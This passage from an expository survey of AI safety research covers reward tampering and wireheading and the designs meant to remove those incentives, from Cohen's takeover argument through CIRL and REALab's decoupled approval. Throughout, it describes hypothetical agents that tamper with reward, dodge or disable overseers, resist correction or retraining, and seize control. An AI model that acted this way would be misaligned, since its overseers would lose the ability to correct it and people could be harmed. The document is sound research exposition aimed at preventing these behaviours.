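2. *The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.* Designers could build an agent that plans differently, and Cohen has designed one for which this assumption fails. Cohen also describes a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models predicts. For an untried plan, some model will predict a bad outcome, so the agent avoids it, and when every option looks bad it asks a human mentor to act. Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce rational planners unless designers make a special effort.

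3. *The camera hypothesis is not far less plausible than the box hypothesis to begin with.* For a chess program it probably is. "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than an account of a planet, a computer and a wire. Under AIXI's weights, 30 extra bits would make a hypothesis about a billion times less likely at the start, and at those odds the test in the table would not be worth 0.8 of a reward. Cohen accepts this for chess. But an agent whose job already requires a detailed understanding of cameras and computers needs few extra bits to describe its own.

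4. *Testing is cheap.* It may not be if people are watching. If the agent in the table has an 11% chance of someone noticing the test and switching it off for good, the expected gain disappears. Cohen's view is that a brilliant agent can usually find a cheap experiment. Very short-sighted agents are an exception, since any experiment takes up a large share of the time they care about.

5. *The agent has enough possible actions that some sequence of them would give it lasting control of its reward.* Cohen thinks this would mean taking over the world, because people would otherwise intervene. Designers can try to make the assumption false by restricting the agent's actions, as in the sealed room of BoMAI. The cost is that an agent in such a room can help the outside world only through what its operator understands and carries out.

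6. *A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.* The opponent need not be human, however, and other AI systems of similar ability might stand guard. Cohen replies that guards which also maximise reward would accept an offer to secure their rewards for ever, so they would not stay on our side. The reply has less force if the guards pursue something other than reward, for instance by imitating people.

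AIXI meets the rational planning requirement by construction, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* cites the 2022 paper for the view that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. Each of the six requirements is open to dispute for agents that engineers might build, and Cohen recommends looking for new safety ideas by designing agents that violate at least one.

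### Is a machine that rewards itself harmless?

A machine that feeds itself reward seems useless rather than dangerous. Olds's rats were harmless while they pressed the lever, and a robot that sits in its dock with a 1 in its memory at worst wastes money. Wireheading might even seem to be a safety feature, because a system that could take over the world would have no incentive to do so.

Cohen replies that the agent has to keep the reward coming. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's account of the 2022 paper, describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person onto its camera. Unlike a heroin addict, the agent can still think clearly afterwards, and it might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. It would also use an extraordinary amount of energy to guard against remote dangers such as a comet. Cohen says it can always put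 more energy into "an ever-more-secure fortress", until none is left for people to grow food.

Small risks matter to such an agent because it has nothing else left to improve. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 at each of the next trillion steps, with a one-in-a-million chance that some accident will cost it everything. Reducing that chance to one in ten million raises its expected total by

(10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) × 10¹² = 900,000.

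The podcast's host objected that it would be easier for the agent to hack its own code than to take over the world. Cohen agreed that it might hack its code, but argued that this would not be enough, because people would notice and shut it down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent might not pursue reward at all before a takeover, except to avoid suspicion, because tampering with its reward afterwards could bring so much more.

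The reply depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. If it values each reward at 99% of the one before, its total future reward is worth at most 100, and the same reduction in risk adds less than 0.0001. Almost any reward it gave up to reduce the risk would outweigh that gain. A robot that has only picked up the habit of bumping its reward button against a wall has no plan to defend, and its owner can unplug it. The objection holds for systems like these, which do little harm beyond leaving their work undone, but not for a far-sighted planner that can overpower the people who might stop it.

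### When any reward might be false

The agents so far were designed to maximize the observed reward. An agent could instead be built to maximize the intended reward, using the observed reward only as evidence about it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that this is not enough without further information.

In this model, an agent moves between states, such as the rooms of a house. Each state has an intended reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption rule that turns it into the observed reward. The measure of failure is *regret*, which is how much less intended reward the agent collects than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

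Their example is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Suppose it also observes a reward of 0.8 when it bakes cakes in the kitchen. At least two worlds fit these observations.

| Place | Observed reward | Intended reward if the shower's reading is false | Intended reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
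| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the mirror world, each intended reward is 1 minus its value in the first world, and the corruption rules change so that the robot observes the same thing in both worlds. It must therefore behave the same way in both. If it stays in the kitchen, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.8 a step in the mirror world. If it stays in the shower, these losses are reversed. If it divides its time equally, it loses 0.4 a step in either world, and no other plan has a smaller worst-case loss.

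The theorem extends this to every environment of the kind Everitt and colleagues study. If all intended rewards and all corruption rules are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They do not find this surprising, because unrestricted corruption leaves the observed reward with effectively no connection to the intended one.

Their second result is more troubling because it holds under conditions that should make the task easy: only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. In some of these environments, an agent that maximises the observed reward still has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that uses the observed reward as evidence does just as badly, because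 it can't learn which readings are false and so settles on the state that seems best, which may be corrupt.

The robot can solve this problem with data from outside the shower, but not with more of the same data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns about the reward for being in the shower only while it is there, where the sensor is faulty. If it could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower, the fault would not affect the answer. This is an example of decoupled feedback.

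Everitt and colleagues give two conditions, either of which lets an agent learn a state's intended reward. The agent can observe the reward from somewhere known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2q places when at most q of them are corrupt. If two of five places are corrupt, at least three reports are true, so a majority vote gives the right answer. If every state meets one of these conditions, the agent can learn all the intended rewards, and its average regret falls to zero over time. The reports could come from a supervisor's careful evaluations, or from stories that show what people value.

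This guarantee assumes that the corruption in each place stays fixed. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can change the corruption through its own actions, for example by building a delusion box around itself.

### Choosing at random among good options

When cross-checking is impossible, an agent can still avoid simply choosing the option with the highest observed reward. A *quantiliser*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, picks at random from all the options whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. If the shower is the only faulty place and many good places also exceed the threshold, the robot will probably choose a good one.

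For an agent that can stay in any state it likes, they prove that the average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²,

where q is the number of corrupt states and n is now the total number of states. With one corrupt state in 1,000, the best threshold is about 0.97. The proof assumes that high rewards are common enough for about 32 states to reach it. At most one of these is corrupt, so the agent has about a 97% chance of a true reward of at least 0.97, and its regret is at most about 0.06.

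Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile displayed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. They compared quantilisers with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, over 100 runs of a million steps each. The table shows the average intended reward per step.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 |
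|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, and its observed reward of about 0.92 gave no sign of a problem. The quantilisers did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs. With a single goal tile and a threshold of 0.8, only that tile and the corrupt one met the threshold, and the agent ended up on the corrupt one far more than half the time.

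Quantilisation works best when false rewards are rare and only slightly higher than true ones. In the boat race, going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantiliser that gave up about 20% of its score could choose from many winning strategies. The agent must also choose among different sources of reward, because picking at random from a thousand plans does not help if they all end in the same shower. The general version of their agent accounts for this but needs too much data and computation to be practical.

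Cohen describes a version that learns to imitate people and then acts as a person would on an unusually good day, for example one in the top 10% by reward. It should never do anything that no human would do. But in an unfamiliar situation, a learned imitator can't predict with certainty what a person would do, and it may give a one-in-a-million chance to actions that no person would take. If the designers ask for the best one-in-a-trillion performance, the agent can choose those actions, and it is once again simply maximising reward. To fix this, Cohen suggests an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and asks for another demonstration when it is unsure.

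## The rocks and diamonds world: agents that can edit their own reward function

Quantilisers and cross-checks limit the harm that false rewards can do. Another approach changes what the agent maximises, so that it gains nothing by producing false rewards. Everitt and Hutter, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, analyse several such designs in the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, using the same small world for each.

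The world is a grid with a diamond, some rocks and a goal area, and the agent pushes objects by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each step the agent receives the reward

R = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area),

where D and K are settings in its reward function, each either +1 or −1. The designers installed them the wrong way round, so at first a diamond counts −1 and a rock +1. A user stands on the direct way to the objects, and corrects both settings if the agent passes. The agent can also change the settings itself. Standing on one tile flips the sign of D, and standing on another flips the sign of K.

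| Reward function | One diamond | One rock | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| As installed | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| After the user's correction | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| With both settings at +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

A standard agent, which maximises the reward it will actually receive, makes both settings +1 and gathers both rocks and diamonds. If it avoids the user, it only needs to step on the tile for D once. Everitt and Hutter count that step as tampering. They also count the detour around the user, because the designers were relying on the user to correct the function.

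### Following the arrows

Everitt and Hutter draw *causal influence diagrams* to find such incentives. Each node is a variable, marked as a decision by the agent, a reward or something else, and an arrow means that one variable can affect another. An *instrumental goal* is something the agent can bring about that raises its reward. Changing a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward.

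The standard agent's actions can affect its reward along two kinds of path. One runs through the positions of the objects, and this is the kind the designers want the agent to use. The other runs through the settings. If a new design removes every path through the settings, the agent has no incentive to change them, however capable it becomes.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing *can* affect another. If the installed function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the path through the settings would still be there, but tampering could not raise the reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that no test based only on the arrows could do better, at least for a single decision. Its examples include a system that picks posts to win clicks. The posts affect users' opinions and the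 opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to polarise its users.

Another rule is that if every path from a variable to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to learn more from it.

The method depends on the designers drawing an arrow for every influence that exists in the real world. It also describes agents that maximise the stated objective, which a trained system might not do.

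### Judging the future by today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, while designing a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. In *Gödel Machines* (2007), the program makes a change only once it has proved that the change is useful. It judges usefulness by its present utility function, even when the change would replace that function. Everitt and Hutter call the general idea *current-reward-function optimisation*. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the states of the world, and F₁, F₂ and so on the reward functions in force at each step. A standard agent maximises

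F₁(S₁) + F₂(S₂) + F₃(S₃) + …,

while at step 1 the new agent maximises

F₁(S₁) + F₁(S₂) + F₁(S₃) + ….

Since F₂ and F₃ do not appear in the second sum, raising the rewards they give gains the agent nothing.

However, the agent uses F₂ at step 2, and F₂ may differ from F₁. The agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. How it responds to this possibility depends on whether it foresees the change when it plans.

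Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, illustrate the problem with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 in every situation. An agent types the command if it evaluates each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An agent that evaluates the future with its present function, and foresees how the change would affect its behavior, does not type it, because it predicts that it would stop trying to win, which scores low under its present function. An agent that uses its present function but ignores how the change would affect its behavior is indifferent. It expects to keep playing good chess either way, so it might type the command by accident.

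In the rocks and diamonds world, the agent that foresees changes to its reward function protects the wrong function. It walks round the user, leaves the settings tiles alone and gathers rocks. Omohundro predicted this kind of behaviour in *The basic AI drives* (2008), arguing that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Hibbard proved a version of this, showing that an optimal agent *can* leave itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that every optimal agent that foresees such changes makes only modifications that are harmless as judged by its original function.

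This is desirable only if the original function is right. If the function is wrong, the agent resists correction. An agent that learns its goals by updating the function has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually means giving up some expected reward.

The agent that ignores changes to its reward function plans as if its current function will govern everything it does later. It sets out to gather rocks by the direct route. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes by, has its reward function corrected and gathers diamonds instead. This outcome depends on where the user stands, since the agent has no reason to seek a correction either.

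The idea of ignoring the change comes from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the walk, work outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average. A robot that treats the interruptions as part of the task learns to stay indoors, although the designers care more about the boxes outside.

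Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning method. After each action, Q-learning and a similar method called Sarsa both revise their estimate of what the action is worth:

- Q-learning uses the reward plus γ times the value of the *best* next action.
- Sarsa uses the reward plus γ times the value of the next action the agent *actually* took.

If a person forces the next action, Sarsa uses that action in its estimate but Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still converges on the best behaviour for a world without interruptions. The proof requires some early interruptions to fail, at a rate that shrinks towards zero, so that the agent can explore enough.

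*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an agent learns to take interventions into account does not depend on whether its learning method is on-policy or off-policy, as researchers had suspected it did. On-policy methods such as Sarsa evaluate the behaviour the agent is following, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning can evaluate a different one. If Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of recording the forced one, it is still on-policy but ends up behaving like Q-learning. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, take interventions into account, so they may favour a policy that hides from its supervisor or disables an off switch. However, an agent that ignores interventions will not learn to avoid damaging its own arm.

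### Three assumptions

Everitt and Hutter's conclusions about these agents depend on assumptions that correspond to missing arrows in the diagrams.

*The reward function is private.* It affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other agents can read the function, since the agent might then rewrite it to convince them it will cooperate.

*The reward function is uninformative.* The agent can't use it to predict what will happen next in the world. If the user's reaction to a changed function would reveal something useful, this assumption fails and the agent has a reason to change the function and watch. The agent that ignores changes does not need the assumption, because it plans as if it would never see the later functions.

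*The reward function is state-based*, meaning that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the contents of the function itself. If the installed function instead added 5 points whenever D was +1, even an agent that judged the future by its present function would step on the tile for D. Designers might deliberately break this assumption by penalizing any self-modification. Everitt and colleagues advise against this because the penalty would also discourage useful changes, such as making the code run faster.

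### Cancelling the incentive

*Indifference methods* adjust an agent's reward so that it gains nothing by making a particular event more or less likely. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates them with a robot working at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where its reward is +1 for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband and −1 for each drink it gives to someone without one. Half the visitors are adults, and appearance indicates age correctly two times in three. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification. A person checks 1% of the visitors and corrects any mistake, and the robot also loses 1 for each correction.

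The robot's expected reward is about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody.

One repair is to make the drinks reward depend on whether the visitor *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't affect that. Another is to make the robot act as if a person will check every visitor. The designers can do this without giving it a false belief, by fixing its total reward at a constant whenever nobody checks, so that its choices affect its reward only when somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two produce the same behaviour, as long as the robot cannot influence whether a check takes place.

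They also describe a payment for the moment when the robot moves from the door to the bar:

payment = (best expected future reward from the old job) − (expected future reward from the new job).

Extra wristbands raise the second term, so they lower the payment by exactly as much as they raise the later earnings. The robot therefore has no reason to prepare for the bar while it is at the door. But it also has no incentive to preserve the payment rule, because it loses nothing by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the whole second term, which would make the rule more stable.

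### Learning what the user wants

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists making an agent uncertain about its reward function as a third approach, besides making it indifferent to corrections or ignorant of them. In Everitt and Hutter's version, *direct learning*, the agent maximises the intended reward and treats the user's actions as evidence about that reward. In the rocks and diamonds world, the agent visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. The agent would learn nothing about what the user wants by flipping the settings itself.

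The best-known design of this type is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a two-player game. Only the human knows the reward function, but the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward. If the robot learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it therefore makes coffee for the owner and does not start wanting coffee itself.

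The human has a reason to teach because both players benefit when the robot learns. In an example from the paper, the human makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of staples and paperclips. A staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49, but the robot starts with no idea of these preferences. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. After seeing this, the robot would conclude that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the pair is worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

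Solving such games takes a great deal of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that their game is exponentially easier to solve than the general problem of two cooperating players with private information, because the reward function is the only private information. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by a further exponential factor and relaxes the assumption that the human acts rationally.

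A harder problem is that direct learning needs a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this relationship from its own data, and the designers have to supply it. They might assume that people usually choose better actions over worse ones. This assumption fails if the agent has deceived or threatened the user, because the user's actions then no longer show what they want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which a mistake in the reward model removes the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The agent obeys only while it believes the command is evidence about which actions are valuable. Carey would prefer a guarantee that needs just one small, verified module to be correct.

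Even a correct model may leave the agent unsure of the person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is the only ideal one for a first goal but one of two ideal actions for a second. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the two goals equally likely, and the person always acts ideally, picking at random between equally good actions. Seeing the person take that action raises the agent's confidence in the first goal only to two thirds. If both goals have exactly the same ideal actions, watching the person doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

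The agent also has an incentive to learn. If the user's feedback meets conditions like the three above, then by the rule about information, the agent's only reason to influence that feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually desirable, but Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

### What the function would have become

A *counterfactual agent* does not need a hand-written model of human behaviour. It maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the rocks and diamonds world, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

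Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain the idea with an envelope. If someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write an easy one and put it in. If the instruction refers to the function that *would have been* there if nobody had switched the agent on, writing a new one achieves nothing. They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* when its result depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions cannot change, and *riggable* when the agent can push the expected result in a direction it prefers.

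Some processes are neither. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Each reward is still equally likely, so the swap doesn't change the expected result. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

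Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual method on a small grid. An agent can ask either parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. It loses 0.1 per step. The father is closer, but the experiment treats the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent adopts the career recommended by the first parent it asks, and stays evenly divided between the two careers if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give. Both agents know how likely each combination of answers is. The table shows their expected reward by the mother's standard.

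| What the agents know beforehand | What the standard agent does | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either parent may say either, independently | Asks the father | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but either answer is possible | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

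In the second case, the standard agent avoids the question because the answer would leave it with a goal that earns less reward. The counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would say, so avoiding her doesn't change its goal.

The method requires the agent to predict what people would have done if it had acted differently, so whatever determines their behaviour must work the same way in both cases. The agent may also ignore a real correction. Suppose the household robot breaks a vase, and the owner adds a penalty for breaking things. If the safe policy was to stay in the dock, the vase would have survived and the owner would never have added the penalty, so the robot disregards it. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

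Everitt and Hutter suggest combining approaches. An agent could learn the intended reward while ignoring possible changes to its *learning process*, so it would not resist them. If the learning started to go wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the currently installed reward function.

### Fooling the function instead of editing it

An agent that doesn't edit its reward function can still feed it false information, as with the delusion box. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived, so it stops driving.

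In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Visiting one special tile adds a fake diamond to its view, and visiting another adds a fake rock. The fakes behave like pictures taped to the camera lens, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. A standard agent fills its view with four fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

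If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs to see where it is going. If they use separate cameras, the agent can spoof the reward function's input without losing its own view, so it no longer has that reason.

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. In this grid, the function could give a reward only if the agent has moved one step up, then one step to the right, and then stopped, which is the best way to bring in the diamond. A suitable function exists whenever some fixed plan reliably does the task, but designers who know the plan could program it directly. A useful function would have to recognise success by many different routes, which is much harder to write. Using the history also does not protect the function from editing, because a function that has been replaced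 can no longer penalise the agent.

The other remedy develops Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from the agent's model of the world. The reward function takes as input the agent's *belief state*, a summary of what the agent has inferred from its history. In the grid, the agent sees the real diamond before it adds any fakes, and clearing the lens would reveal the diamond again. Keeping track of the diamond's true position therefore helps the model predict future observations, so training encourages the model to represent that position in the belief state, where the reward function can use it. If no future observation could reveal the diamond, training would not encourage the model to keep track of it.

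However, the format of an agent's beliefs can change. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model lists the same two probabilities in the opposite order. A reward function that treats the first number as the probability of "clean" would then reward the agent for a dirty floor. An agent that foresees this may resist retraining to preserve its current model. An agent that plans as if its current model would stay in use has no incentive to interfere with retraining, if the reward function is fixed and the model is private in the sense above.

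The function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent may be able to earn rewards by adopting those beliefs. Everitt and Hutter expect beliefs to be interpretable at least in principle, because an agent with no incentive to alter its model keeps a stable relationship between its beliefs and the world.

Designers can give an agent belief-based rewards and have it use its current reward function, ignoring future changes to that function. Under Everitt and Hutter's assumptions, such an agent has no incentive to edit the function or falsify its inputs. It would still exploit a badly written function, as the boat-racing agent did. As a next step, Everitt and Hutter suggest turning the designs into practical learning algorithms and testing them in settings where tampering is possible.

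## REALab: scoring a proposed action separately from the action taken

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which an agent can tamper with its reward by pushing things around. The agent steers a figure through rooms and collects apples. Its reward is the distance between two blocks on the floor, which it can push, carry or throw like any other object. In the rocks and diamonds world, the designers instead added tampering by hand, as special tiles that flip a setting.

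Ordinary simulators send the reward straight to the learning program through a protected channel, but REALab has no such channel. A companion paper used REALab to test *decoupled approval*, a training method in which the agent takes one action and requests feedback on another.

### A reward made of two blocks

At each step, a program called the feedback provider writes a number by moving one of the blocks, the *offset block*, to that distance from where the other, the *base block*, originally stood. The agent then reads the number as the actual gap between the blocks.

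Suppose the base block starts at position 5. To give a reward of 1, the feedback provider moves the offset block to position 6, and the agent reads 6 − 5 = 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 16, it reads 11, but the feedback provider corrects the block's position when it gives the next reward. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −5, every later reading is 10 too high, because the feedback provider still measures from 5.

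The two kinds of shove represent brief and lasting interference with an evaluator. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. It might get the user addicted to games, because a user with simple, predictable wishes is easier to satisfy. A block is a crude model of a person, but an agent that raises every rating by changing the user receives the same numbers as one that alters each rating before it arrives.

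Kumar and colleagues call REALab a unit test, a small check that a software component must pass before anyone relies on it. A method that tampers in REALab should make developers very wary of using it elsewhere, but a method that passes might still fail in the real world. One reason is that agents can collect apples without noticing the blocks. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance.

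### True feedback and observed feedback

The formal model behind REALab extends the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. It adds questions, and a rule that can distort the answers. Each step goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends the evaluator a query k.
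2. The evaluator gives the *true feedback*, δ(s, k).
3. The action takes the world to a new state, s′.
4. The agent receives the *observed feedback*, c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the *corruption function*.

In REALab, the corruption function follows from the physics of the blocks, so nobody has to write it. The model keeps the intended reward, which measures how well the agent did, separate from the feedback that trains the agent. The designers can choose any kind of feedback, such as rewards, demonstrations or approval. The model assumes the true feedback is accurate, so it covers tampering but not mistakes in the scoring rule.

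If the corruption function can be anything at all, no method can learn reliably, as the 2017 theorem about the house robot and the shower showed. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, therefore study corruption that adds the same amount to every answer:

c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′).

The amount c(s′) depends on the state of the world, and therefore on what the agent has just done, but not on the question. Pushing a block usually has this effect, because it shifts whatever number the blocks were going to show.

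### Asking about actions

The method builds on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for *approval-directed agents*, which take the action they expect their overseer to rate most highly. Because the rating already reflects an action's likely consequences, these agents can choose each action without considering later ratings.

The essay *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* reassesses the proposal and compares it with agents that judge the future by their present reward function, and so have no reason to rewrite that function. Similarly, a robot has no reason to brainwash its owner if the owner rates the plan beforehand. The owner might be delighted with the robot's work after being brainwashed, but would hate the plan now.

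In practice, though, the rating has to reach the agent, and the action may corrupt it on the way. For example, the household robot might pull on the button's wire and then ask the owner to rate that action. The owner correctly disapproves, but the loose wire sends a 10, so standard training makes wire-pulling more likely.

One solution is for the robot to describe each action and wait for a rating before it moves, so the action can't corrupt its own rating. But a person would have to respond before every step, which Uesato and colleagues consider impractical.

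Decoupled approval avoids the wait. At each step, the robot draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks about the other, then learns only from the answer. For example, it might vacuum the rug while asking the owner about pulling the wire, and the owner's low mark makes wire-pulling less likely. The robot will sometimes pull the wire and corrupt an answer, but pulling the wire doesn't make that answer any more or less likely to be about vacuuming.

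Both actions come from the same policy so that the questions are about things the robot might do in situations it actually gets into. The 2017 work on corrupted rewards described a more complete separation, in which the feedback can be about a different state.

### The algorithm and the proof

A policy gradient method changes a policy's settings directly, making an action more likely in proportion to its score. Write the policy as π and its settings as θ. The version with decoupled approval repeats these steps:

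1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a and, independently, a query k from π.
3. Carry out a, and ask for approval of k.
4. Receive the observed approval d̃ = δ(s, k) + c(s′).
5. Change the settings: θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s).

Here α is the size of the learning step, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to change the settings to make k more likely. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, so that k = a, this is the ordinary policy gradient method with approval as the reward.

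The proof that corruption cancels out is short. The average update, before multiplying by α, is

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · ∇ log π(k | s)].

The query was a separate draw, so it has no influence on the next state s′, and the average splits into two parts:

E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last factor is zero. It is the sum of π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) over all possible queries, which equals the sum of ∇π(k | s). The probabilities always add up to 1, so any change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. The corruption therefore disappears from the average, however large it is, leaving the update the agent would have received from true feedback.

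The average can't be split this way in ordinary training, because the proposed action k and the action taken a are the same. When the agent asks for feedback on tampering, that feedback is therefore always corrupted by the tampering itself.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a robot can either work or tamper, and picks each half the time. The owner gives work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever score is on its way to the robot.

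| What the robot does | Answer about work | Answer about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers | 11 | 10 |

A robot that asks about its own action gets 1 for work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, all four combinations of the action taken and the action asked about are equally common. The average answer is then (1 + 11)/2 = 6 for work and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for tampering, so the robot learns to work.

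The gap stays at 1 however often the robot tampers. If it tampers with probability q, both averages rise by 10q.

Individual updates can still go the wrong way. Suppose the robot's chance of working is the logistic function of a single parameter θ. When working and tampering are equally likely, the update direction is +½ for work and −½ for tampering, so the four cases change θ by +0.5, 0, +5.5 and −5. The average change is +0.25, which is small compared with +5.5 and −5. The corruption cancels only over many steps, so a robot with little data might drift towards tampering by chance. When the robot asks about its own action, the average change is −2.25, which favours tampering.

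The owner in this example can give tampering a 0 without knowing what tampering is, because it leaves the room untidy. Uesato and colleagues value this property because evaluators can't be expected to recognise every form of tampering. The same property means the method gives the agent no particular reason to *avoid* tampering. If two routes to the apples are equally good and one knocks a block over, the agent is indifferent between them.

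### How the same idea can fail in Q-learning

Uesato and colleagues found that Q-learning can still teach an agent to tamper, even when it asks about an action separate from the one taken and updates the estimate of that separate action's value. Their example uses the same scores of 1 for work, 0 for tampering and an extra 10 after tampering.

This happens because the policy changes during training. While the policy favors tampering, the agent mostly tampers and mostly queries tampering, so the answers to those queries tend to include the extra 10. Once the policy favors work, the agent mostly works and queries work, and the extra 10 is gone. The estimate for work then falls sharply, and the agent goes back to tampering. The action and the query are independent on any single step, but over the whole of training, queries about tampering tend to coincide with tampering.

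The remedy is to make each update larger when the agent was less likely to ask that question. Corruption then shifts both estimates by the same amount on average at every step. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences in true approval.

They ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the agent favoured work more than 80% of the time. The corrected method did so in 98% of runs, the uncorrected one in 15%, and Q-learning in which the agent asked about the action it took in none. The decoupled policy gradient method did so in 95%. This method failed when the agent initially preferred tampering so strongly that it rarely asked about work.

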